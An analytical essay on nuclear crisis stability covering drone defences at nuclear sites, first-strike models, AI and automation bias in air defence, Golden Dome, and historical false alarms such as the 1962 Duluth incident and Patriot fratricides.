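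Today's site defences can make a crisis calmer only by protecting targets that drones or saboteurs could otherwise destroy, such as parked bombers, missile trucks, radars and command posts. A gun with a range of 400 metres can't stop a ballistic warhead falling at several kilometres a second. Missiles in silos mostly have to survive nuclear attack, and for that the hardness of the silo matters far more than the guns beside it.

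Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, supplied equations for that kind of attack. If two sides each have 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece, and the attacker aims 70 per cent of its warheads at the other side's missiles, each missile faces 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 warheads on average. If one warhead destroys its target with probability p, a missile survives with probability (1 − p)^2.1. Canavan calculates the damage from n warheads on 1,000 targets as 1 − e^(−n/1000), so each extra warhead adds less. The attacker's other 900 warheads, aimed at other targets, do damage of 0.59, which is the loss from being struck first (L2). The loss from striking first (L1) depends on how many warheads survive to retaliate.

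| Chance that one warhead destroys its target | Missiles that survive | Warheads left to retaliate | L1 | L1 / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | about 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 15% | about 440 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 34% | about 1,030 | 0.64 | 1.08 |

In the bottom row, an attacker would do worse by striking first than by letting the other side strike first. Canavan thought 60 to 80 per cent was realistic in 1997. These figures are for a side that cares only about limiting its own damage. Canavan also modelled sides that want to do harm, and found that this hardly changed the result at 60 per cent.

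A low ratio does not by itself make war likely. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) analysed models in which crises stay completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. As in Ellsberg's formula, the advantage matters only once a leader thinks war is likely enough, so guards around bombers do little on an ordinary day and matter more as leaders' fear of war grows.

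Protecting a command post against drones and raiding parties also weakens the motive that Narang saw for early delegation of launch authority in Pakistan and North Korea, though a missile may still destroy it. Any claim that better guards have persuaded a government to delegate later rests on inference.

### Secure states and risky machines

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, extends the argument from launch decisions to the use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. AI can give a nuclear force more speed and endurance but make it less reliable. A state may accept that risk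 if it expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack, but it has little need for the speed if it expects its weapons to survive.

Horowitz finds some support in what governments say. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, when the US Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, the head of its nuclear forces, Robin Rand, said the plane would have a crew because of its nuclear mission. Russia thinks its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. It has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be similarly tempted. A small force gains more from an uncrewed aircraft or submarine that can stay out for months, even if nobody aboard could correct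 a mistake.

Besides fear of attack, Horowitz considers that an autocrat may prefer machines because soldiers might disobey or join a coup. But armed forces want weapons that work and leaders dislike limiting their own options, so Horowitz doubts that many states would hand a nuclear decision entirely to machines. Some uses of AI may even help, since software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to work out whether the warning is false.

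Much then depends on how far people trust the machines, and Horowitz expects trust to move through three stages. At first, users overestimate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust eventually comes to match its performance. Horowitz cites the American Civil War as an example of excessive distrust, because leading Union generals kept to muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were already available. The most dangerous moment comes when enthusiasm leads armed forces to field a system that still has serious faults. A little distrust can be useful, since an operator who doubts a reliable warning system will check its alarms.

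An automatic gun at a bomber base could go through the same stages. Its crew might at first leave it in automatic mode in weather or traffic that nobody had tested it in. After it hit something friendly, commanders might distrust it and switch it off even though engineers had since made it reliable, which would leave the bombers exposed.

Horowitz concedes that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to support "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on stability. The little that is known about guns at nuclear sites loosely fits the theory. Russia has reportedly fielded a gun with an automatic mode at its silos, while American guards still choose their targets. But Russia is also fighting a neighbour that sends drones against its bases, which would explain the gun even if the theory about confidence were wrong. If Horowitz is right, the states with the most exposed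 forces would gain the most stability from guarding them, but they would also be the most willing to let the guns fire on their own.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Some of the equipment that guards a state's own submarines and missile trucks can also search for another state's. Underwater sensors that detect intruders near a submarine port could detect foreign submarines if laid in a strait. A drone that scouts the road ahead of a missile convoy could search for a convoy in another country. A rival that sees such equipment leave the factory can't tell whether it will guard its owner's forces or search for the rival's.

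Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that technology was making nuclear forces more vulnerable. States protect these weapons chiefly by hardening or hiding them, and Lieber and Press thought that accurate missiles could increasingly destroy hardened weapons and better sensors could increasingly find hidden ones. Horowitz describes how AI could increase this vulnerability. Drones would watch missile trucks for long periods, algorithms would combine their pictures with other intelligence almost at once, and accurate conventional missiles would then strike the trucks. At sea, sensors in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy programme, tried to train software to track submarines better than people do.

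After an attacker locates a truck, the position has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to reach the truck, which by then has moved. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck that sets off when a satellite detects it could be nearly seven kilometres away ten minutes later. To disarm a country, an attacker must hit every truck at the same time while the defender tries to hide them. Horowitz thinks that so much could go wrong that a leader would probably hesitate.

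Underwater drones also face physical limits. They have to be quiet, stay out for long periods and carry their own power, and they cannot easily report what they find because water blocks most radio signals. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with the software.

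Horowitz adds that these dangers grow if AI advances faster than most experts assumed, and it has. The article cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that software able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, but AI was doing such research by 2026. Better software helps with combining images and predicting routes but does much less for batteries, underwater radio or missile flight times, so the argument now depends more on those limits than it did.

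Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and doubts that more data would solve the problem at all. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), explains his reasoning. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and the data can't supply that theory. Many different arrangements of real and decoy launchers could also produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements, but each reading has to be checked against all the others, and the computing required can grow faster than anyone can add computers. The answer may then come too late, after the launchers have moved.

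Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, points out two gaps in the computational argument. It holds for the worst possible case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough if its simplifying assumptions are sound. These gaps may not help the searching state much, because a state that hides its launchers will try to make them as hard to find as it can, and a disarming strike that is only approximately right leaves some launchers able to fire.

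Geist's strongest argument is that a state whose launchers become easier to find will respond. It can build decoys, jam sensors and change its routines, and it can test these measures against its own forces, which it knows better than any attacker. AI can help with all of this, and Geist expects it to help the hider most. Lin recalls that bombers responded to radar by jamming it and flying low, and that missile designers responded to interceptors with decoys and multiple warheads. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's picture of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's approach to superintelligent AI could open the way for a disarming preventive strike.

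A state's fear that its missiles can be found can do damage even if the search would fail. An earlier RAND report, co-written by Geist and published after workshops in 2017, warned that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles might undermine a state's sense of security. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) named North Korea, China and Russia as states that rely on mobile missiles. A leader would also have to trust an AI system before relying on it to attack. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the analyst Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A state whose missiles are being tracked can't count on a president rejecting such a claim.

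Much depends on the size and variety of the arsenal. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, and failing against one does not change its chances against the next.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers | Chance that none survives | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
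| 99% | 100 | 37% | 1 |

An attacker with a nine-in-ten chance of destroying each launcher should expect about ten out of a hundred to survive, each with a missile that may carry several warheads. Against ten launchers, the same attacker has about a one-in-three chance of destroying them all, a chance a desperate leader might take. Having several kinds of launcher also helps. Russia and the United States have submarines, silos and bombers, so one breakthrough in tracking would not expose all their weapons. Britain depends on submarines alone, and North Korea mostly on launchers hidden on land. Saving a few launchers that would otherwise have been lost can determine whether a small force can retaliate at all, but it changes little for a large one.

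### When a shield looks like preparation for an attack

Unlike guns around a silo, which protect only weapons, a nationwide missile defence can also weaken an enemy's retaliation, so Kent and Thaler worried about any defence that was more than modest. Golden Dome, the American plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025, has reopened the question. It is meant to defend against missiles from any adversary, with weapons on land, at sea and in space.

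The first version will be much smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced in September 2026 that its first stage, due by 2028, would guard against an attack by a "rogue" state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage will mostly connect systems the Pentagon already has, and a second stage with newer technology is due by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be the existing interceptors in Alaska with a few additions, including extra protection for Washington and for Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces.

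Defending Washington with interceptors appears stabilising, because if the president and the nuclear headquarters can survive a surprise attack, the United States has less need to launch on warning. But Washington is also a city, and a rival can't distinguish interceptors that protect the ability to order retaliation from those that protect the government's homes and offices.

The size of an attack raises the same difficulty. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego think a shield against a full Russian or Chinese attack is out of reach. In War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, they list smaller attacks that a more limited shield might have to stop. A limited strike by Russia or China, meant to coerce, might involve about 60 warheads, and an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine about 100. They also list "ragged retaliation", the disorganised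 reply of a country that has just lost most of its weapons. A shield that could stop 100 warheads from a submarine could also stop 100 that had survived an American first strike.

In Canavan's equations, a small shield lowers the ratio of L1 to L2 much more when the force it faces is exposed than when that force is well protected. If each attacking warhead works 80 per cent of the time, about 100 warheads survive to retaliate, and a shield that stopped 100 would cut the ratio from 0.16 to almost nothing. The same shield would cut it from 0.60 to 0.48 if attacking warheads worked 60 per cent of the time, and from 1.08 to 1.02 if they worked 40 per cent of the time. China and North Korea therefore have more cause for alarm than Russia, and guarding their own forces better is one way to reduce it.

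A missile shield can alarm rivals even if it is ineffective. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that rivals plan for what a defence might become as well as what it can do now, and that the programme's large ambitions and budgets encourage them to prepare for the worst. The presidential order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch. The Russian or Chinese government could easily see this combination as a plan to destroy most of its missiles on the ground and intercept the rest.

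Russia and China have said much the same. In May 2025 the two governments jointly called the Golden Dome project deeply destabilising. In October 2026 Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said it would soon put strike weapons into space, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. The agency also reported a ministry warning on 4 December that dangerous American steps in space were bringing the world closer to a point of no return, though that warning was about weapons tests in space generally. A commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post predicted in August that the shield would provoke an arms race without protecting the United States from Russia or China. Both governments have an interest in sounding alarmed whatever they privately think, so changes in their forces are better evidence than their statements. In 2018 President Putin presented new Russian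 weapons as a response to America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, and Lamb and Grego expect more such responses.

Automation makes the shield's behaviour harder for a rival to interpret. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the shield's command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could move towards more automation as a threat accelerated. One reason to automate is that an interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine burns, and in a large attack nobody could approve each shot in time. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system may then take on its own. They found contracts for interceptors and launches but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. A rival would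 know even less, and could not tell whether a change of mode meant that Washington feared an attack or had decided to launch one.

The plan also complicates Horowitz's theory. The United States has perhaps the most secure second-strike forces in the world, yet it is planning one of the most automated defences. This does not necessarily refute the theory, which concerns warning and launch more than interception, and an interceptor fired in error would kill far fewer people than a nuclear missile. But the plan suggests that confidence in one's own weapons does not restrain automation everywhere, and restrains it least in tasks that are too fast for people.

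It is uncertain how much of the shield will be built. Guetlein puts its cost at about $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian account of Bloomberg's reporting from December, gives the office's estimate for space-based interceptors alone as more than $700 billion. The Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several other firms from parts of the interceptor competition, and Guetlein has said he won't proceed with the interceptors if they cost too much. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, doubt the need for them. Flight tests should begin in 2027, and the Space Force hopes to demonstrate an interceptor connected to the wider system in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein,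 del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

Rivals may respond long before then, and their cheapest response would reduce stability. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and Lamb and Grego note that Russia could quickly add warheads to missiles it already has. In Canavan's model, stability falls as each missile carries more warheads, because one hit then destroys several. With 1,000 missiles a side, striking first costs as much as striking second when each missile carries one or two warheads, but far less when each carries many. Russia could end up with enough warheads to overwhelm the shield, but with silos that are more tempting to attack.

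Bombers are a safer way to get past a missile shield because they are slow and their crews can turn back. Kent and Thaler argued that both sides would need effective bomber forces for any shift from relying on retaliation to relying on defence. Golden Dome may eventually threaten bombers too, since the order covers aircraft and drones. Until it does, a growing American shield gives Russia more reason to protect its bombers on their airfields and makes any drone attack on them more alarming.

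## How could a defence's mistake set off a nuclear alert?

Defences that protect bombers from drones can also fire at something harmless. No public record shows an automated gun at a nuclear site firing at a harmless target. The closest case, in October 1962, involved an armed sentry, a badly wired alarm and what was probably a bear. The political scientist Scott Sagan found it in declassified records and described it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons.

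### The bear at Duluth

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, and American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The Air Force scattered 161 interceptors, fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, so that one attack could not destroy them all. According to Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021), which draws on an interview with Sagan, the interceptors could fire missiles with 1.5-kiloton nuclear warheads. Each had a single pilot, and Sagan said the pilot's determination and training were the only safeguards against a launch.

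Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the security fence. Military planners expected Soviet saboteurs to strike before any nuclear attack. The guard fired at the figure and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field, a Wisconsin airfield hosting some of the interceptors, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's summary of Sagan's account. The klaxon that signalled pilots to take off sounded instead.

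The pilots knew that nobody would hold a practice alert at DEFCON 3. *Nuclear close calls*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes Sagan as writing that they "fully believed that a nuclear war was starting". They started their engines, and by the time the base commander contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, the first aircraft were starting down the runway. An officer drove a car out to them, flashing its lights, and the aircraft stopped.

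*The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history written soon after the events by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, places the mix-up at Duluth. In this account, a fighter squadron there could not identify the signal and sent its aircraft out to be safe, but they were recalled before take-off. The history also records that the squadron had moved its dispersed aircraft to Volk Field on 23 October, so the account may confuse the squadron's home with the place where its aircraft were waiting. A pilot, Dan Barry, also remembered sitting on the tarmac at Volk Field that night. In both versions, a warning about an intruder on a fence reached the pilots as a much more serious alarm.

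Sagan told Racket that nuclear war would still have been "many steps" away if the interceptors had taken off. The more immediate danger was that they would meet American bombers. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had scattered them too, and had not told the air defenders. Eight B-47s landed at Duluth on 23 October to the complete surprise of airport staff. McMullen and colleagues add that the regional air defence headquarters did not have some of the routes the bombers would fly in a war, so it could not be sure of letting them through. An interceptor pilot who thought the war had begun, and who had a nuclear missile ready to fire, might have met an unidentified jet bomber in the dark.

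A call to Duluth and a car with flashing lights stopped the mistaken alert, but neither was a safeguard designed for the purpose. Most links between the regional command centres and the temporary bases were single ordinary lines, and the Air Force was still looking for enough control tower operators, which may be why a car was needed. The Air Force later changed the klaxon system. But in October 1973, during another DEFCON 3 alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recognised the error and recalled them.

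### Normal accidents and careful organisations

Sagan used the Duluth case to test a theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the theory rests on two properties of a system. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* when a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, however careful the operators are.

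In the alarm network of 1962, a guard's shot at a fence in Minnesota interacted unexpectedly with a wiring fault more than 300 kilometres away. The alarms passed from base to base automatically, so no one had a chance to ask what the guard had seen.

Perrow was especially doubtful about redundancy, adding spare devices in case one fails, because each addition makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Sagan found the same problem in nuclear command, where supposedly independent backups shared a hidden weakness. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost every link to the air defence headquarters and to its missile-warning radars at once. Because the links were thought to run by separate routes, an attack seemed likely, and bomber crews started their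 engines. Then the crew of a B-52 flying near the radar station in Greenland reached it by radio and reported that nothing had happened. The links had failed together because they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

Sagan also thought that organisations learn badly from their mistakes because people protect their own unit's interests and reputation. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, makes a similar point about secrecy in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Specialists who aren't allowed to share what went wrong cannot easily correct it, and the Soviet record is so thin that outsiders can't tell whether anyone corrected the mistakes.

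Other researchers are more optimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and firefighting teams. The researchers attributed these organisations' safety to leaders who prioritised it alongside performance, a shared culture that lets people on the spot make decisions, constant learning from small errors, and plenty of redundancy. On this view, a well-run missile base could keep an automated gun safe for decades.

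Dulac and colleagues object that the optimists mostly studied systems that Perrow would not have called complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. On a carrier in peacetime, an officer can delay a landing in bad weather. Combat removes some of that slack, and in 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up too soon. Engineers can simplify a system, loosen the links between its parts or remove the hazard altogether, and none of this adds complexity.

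During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American air defenders worked in near-wartime conditions. They were short of military police, so they put maintenance staff on guard. At an Arizona airfield, a contractor spilled fuel beside an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. The continental air defence commander ordered pilots to ferry nuclear weapons in a configuration that prevented them from dropping the weapons in an emergency, which broke the Air Force's own safety rules. An organisation that has been careful for years may still be less careful in a crisis, when mistakes matter most.

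A single gun inside a silo's fence is fairly simple, and good procedures could probably make it safe. A bomber base that connects radars, jammers, interceptor drones and guns through one computer network, while its own aircraft come and go, is much more like the systems Perrow had in mind.

### Defences that hit their own side

American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have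 identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had a poor view of what else was in the air. They believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, this time after the software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the launchers were on standby but the software was still set to fire automatically. When an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, the missiles launched.

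A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the operating procedure had been largely automatic and that training had taught crews to trust the software. That might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile, so nearly everything on the screen was harmless. The British board also criticised the training, which had taught crews to recognise generic threats but not how to spot false alarms.

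India's case involved less automation and a more dangerous crisis. On 26 February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan, and the next day Pakistani aircraft struck back across the line that divides Kashmir. During the fighting an Indian air defence unit at Srinagar fired a missile at a slow-moving contact near its own base and shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter, killing all six people on board and a civilian on the ground. The head of the Indian Air Force called it a "big mistake" that October. According to Indian press reports, the court of inquiry found that the helicopter's transponder was off and that air traffic staff and the missile unit had coordinated badly. In 2023 a court martial recommended dismissing the officer who had been the base's chief operations officer.

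People chose to fire that missile, so having a person in the loop did not save the helicopter. The Tornado crew died for similar reasons. In both cases the aircraft did not identify itself, and the people with the missiles had incomplete information and expected an attack. All three conditions could easily recur at a base that fears drones in a nuclear crisis.

The Kashmir crisis also shows how little room there can be for such a mistake. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote that India's foreign minister told him that month that India believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. He wrote that Pakistan's army chief feared the same of India. Neither country's foreign ministry has commented on his account, which does not mention the helicopter, and Pompeo had reason to exaggerate his part in calming the two sides.

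### How often would a gun be wrong?

Suppose an automated defence at a missile field detects 30 harmless contacts a night, such as birds, hobby drones and light aircraft, and wrongly engages one in every 10,000. Over a year it detects 30 × 365 = 10,950 harmless contacts. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.9999^10,950, or about 33 per cent. So even with this low error rate, the chance of at least one wrong engagement in the year is about 67 per cent.

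The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, for ten sites together and for a two-week crisis. All the figures are invented and are based on the assumption that errors are independent.

| Wrong engagements per harmless contact | One site, one year | Ten sites, one year | One site, two-week crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | over 99% | 4% |
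| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.04% |

Most wrong engagements would thus happen on ordinary days, when they would be embarrassing and perhaps deadly, but not very dangerous for the world. At the lower error rates, the chance of one during a particular crisis is small, but it grows if the crisis brings more contacts or if commanders set the machine to fire on weaker evidence.

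Karlene Roberts, a researcher in the optimistic school, suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times and did not. A site with 10,950 contacts a year passes that many tests quickly, but could still shoot at something harmless about once a year.

Most alarms can also be false simply because threats are rare. Suppose that one contact in 10,000 is hostile, and that the machine flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million contacts, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. At 30 contacts a night, the operator would see about 110 alarms a year, of which on average one would be real.

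If the machine flags one harmless contact in 100 and the operator mistakenly approves one false alarm in 100, the site wrongly engages one harmless contact in 10,000. If the operator approved one false alarm in ten, that would rise to one in 1,000, or about 11 wrong engagements a year. With no operator, the gun would fire at harmless contacts about 110 times a year. No owner would accept that, so an owner who removed the operator would have to set the machine to flag far fewer contacts, and it would then miss more real drones.

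If a crisis raises the share of hostile contacts to one in 100, half the alarms are real, and an operator is right to approve firing more readily. But the false alarms look just like the real ones, and shooting at the wrong aircraft does the most harm during a crisis.

Real defences can do better than these figures suggest. Closing the airspace removes many harmless contacts, and adding a second sensor that works differently removes many false alarms. The second sensor helps only if the two fail separately. Fog or jamming that blinded a camera and a laser at the same moment would resemble the failure at the Colorado relay station.

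### Trusting the machine

How often an operator approves a false alarm depends partly on automation bias, which psychologists first measured in cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire that no other instrument supported. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared.

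Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simpler task, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges noticed 97 per cent of them. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time. A site guard could make either error, by overlooking a drone that the machine had missed or by shooting at a helicopter that it had wrongly flagged as a threat.

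For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, a task close to air defence. Participants first gave their own answer, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people switched also depended on the difficulty of the task, their self-confidence and how the adviser's competence was described.

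The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained crews might do better, although the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were trained soldiers. Crews might also do worse than the respondents, because they would be tired and afraid, and after a few months with a system they may know just enough about it to trust it too much.

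Training can help a little. In an experiment with only 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen an automated adviser fail in training checked its later advice more carefully, though not always carefully enough. Horowitz thinks armed forces have good reason to train operators against the bias, and he notes that tired, angry or badly trained people also make deadly mistakes without automation. He adds that software for detecting a nuclear attack has to learn from simulated data, since there are hardly any real examples. Drone attacks on nuclear sites are nearly as rare, so the software in a gun meant to stop them may be least reliable during a real attack.

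Unreliable machines have sometimes kept people careful. Podvig thinks one reason Soviet false alarms did no harm was that operators knew how often the equipment failed and tended to blame it. If a gun were right for five years, its operators would gradually lose that protective distrust.

### From a mistaken shot to a nuclear alert

Avin and Amadae (2019) concede in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that it is hard to show convincingly how a fault in a minor system could lead to a nuclear launch. They were writing about hacking, but the same difficulty applies to a misfiring gun. They still think minor systems deserve attention, because armed forces are more willing to automate them than the nuclear command system. A fault could lead to a nuclear alert more easily than to a launch, but several things would still have to go wrong first.

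| Stage | What has to go wrong | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The shot | A defence fires at something harmless | Transponders, closed airspace, an operator who checks |
| The explanation | People take the shot or the wreck for an enemy attack | Records of who fired |
| The spread | Other bases receive an alarm before anyone has checked it | A call to the place where it began |
| The alert | Commanders ready bombers or missiles because of the report | Comparison with other sensors, doubt |
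| The reaction | The rival sees the alert and readies its own forces | Time, direct contact, patience |

At Duluth, everything went wrong up to and including the spread of the alarm, before a call stopped it from going further. At Srinagar, the missile unit hit an Indian helicopter but knew that it had fired, so the air force could work out what had happened. If a gun logs every shot, as the Russian Dym-2 reportedly does, a false explanation is less likely to last. But the log helps only if somebody reads it before acting, and if a bomber explodes on its own runway during a drone scare, people may not think to check.

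Shooting down a foreign aircraft is more dangerous, because the other government does not have the log and may not believe it. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site, but Kennedy held back. In 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American surveillance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, F-4 fighters at Kunsan in South Korea then received orders to load nuclear bombs, and stood down a few hours later. That attack was deliberate, but a government that had lost as many people to a gun's mistake might not quickly accept that the shooting was an accident.

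Alerts are also hard for leaders to control. In October 1962 NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, decided against a NATO alert because he did not want to provoke the Soviet Union. Several commanders under him raised readiness anyway at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The British air marshal in charge of nuclear bombers put them on 15 minutes' notice without the prime minister's authority. Soviet intelligence would have had no way of knowing that these were local decisions.

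Unrelated harmless events can also look like an attack when they are reported together. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and the Soviet fleet on the move. An American general feared that the reports together could set off NATO's plan for nuclear strikes. The aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a routine exercise. A mistaken shot at a bomber base would likewise be harder to explain as an accident if other strange reports arrived the same night.

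Still, people have usually doubted the alarm in time. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to raise readiness to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. Podvig also thinks that writers exaggerate the danger of the best-known Soviet false alarm, in 1983. On an alarm alone, Soviet leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but launched nothing, and then waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In February 2026 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which Podvig runs, said that a reasonably good command system and a strong belief that no attack comes out of the blue "can go a long way to preventing the worst".

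The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation is less reassured. If each of the 20 American incidents it lists had carried only a one per cent chance of disaster, the chance of surviving them all would have been 82 per cent. The one per cent is a guess, and Podvig's account suggests that it is far too high for many incidents. But the absence of disaster so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares confidence based on the absence of nuclear use since 1945 with that of a turkey before Thanksgiving, which expects to be fed again because it always has been.

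Much of what has stopped these errors becomes weaker in a crisis. Operators who would have blamed the equipment a month earlier now expect an attack, commanders have less time to call anyone, and the rival is watching for this sort of alert. Suppose that a mistaken shot has happened, and that each of the four later safeguards independently fails one time in ten. The chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If a severe crisis raises each safeguard's failure rate to one in two, that chance becomes one in 16. A government is also most likely to put its guns in automatic mode during a crisis.

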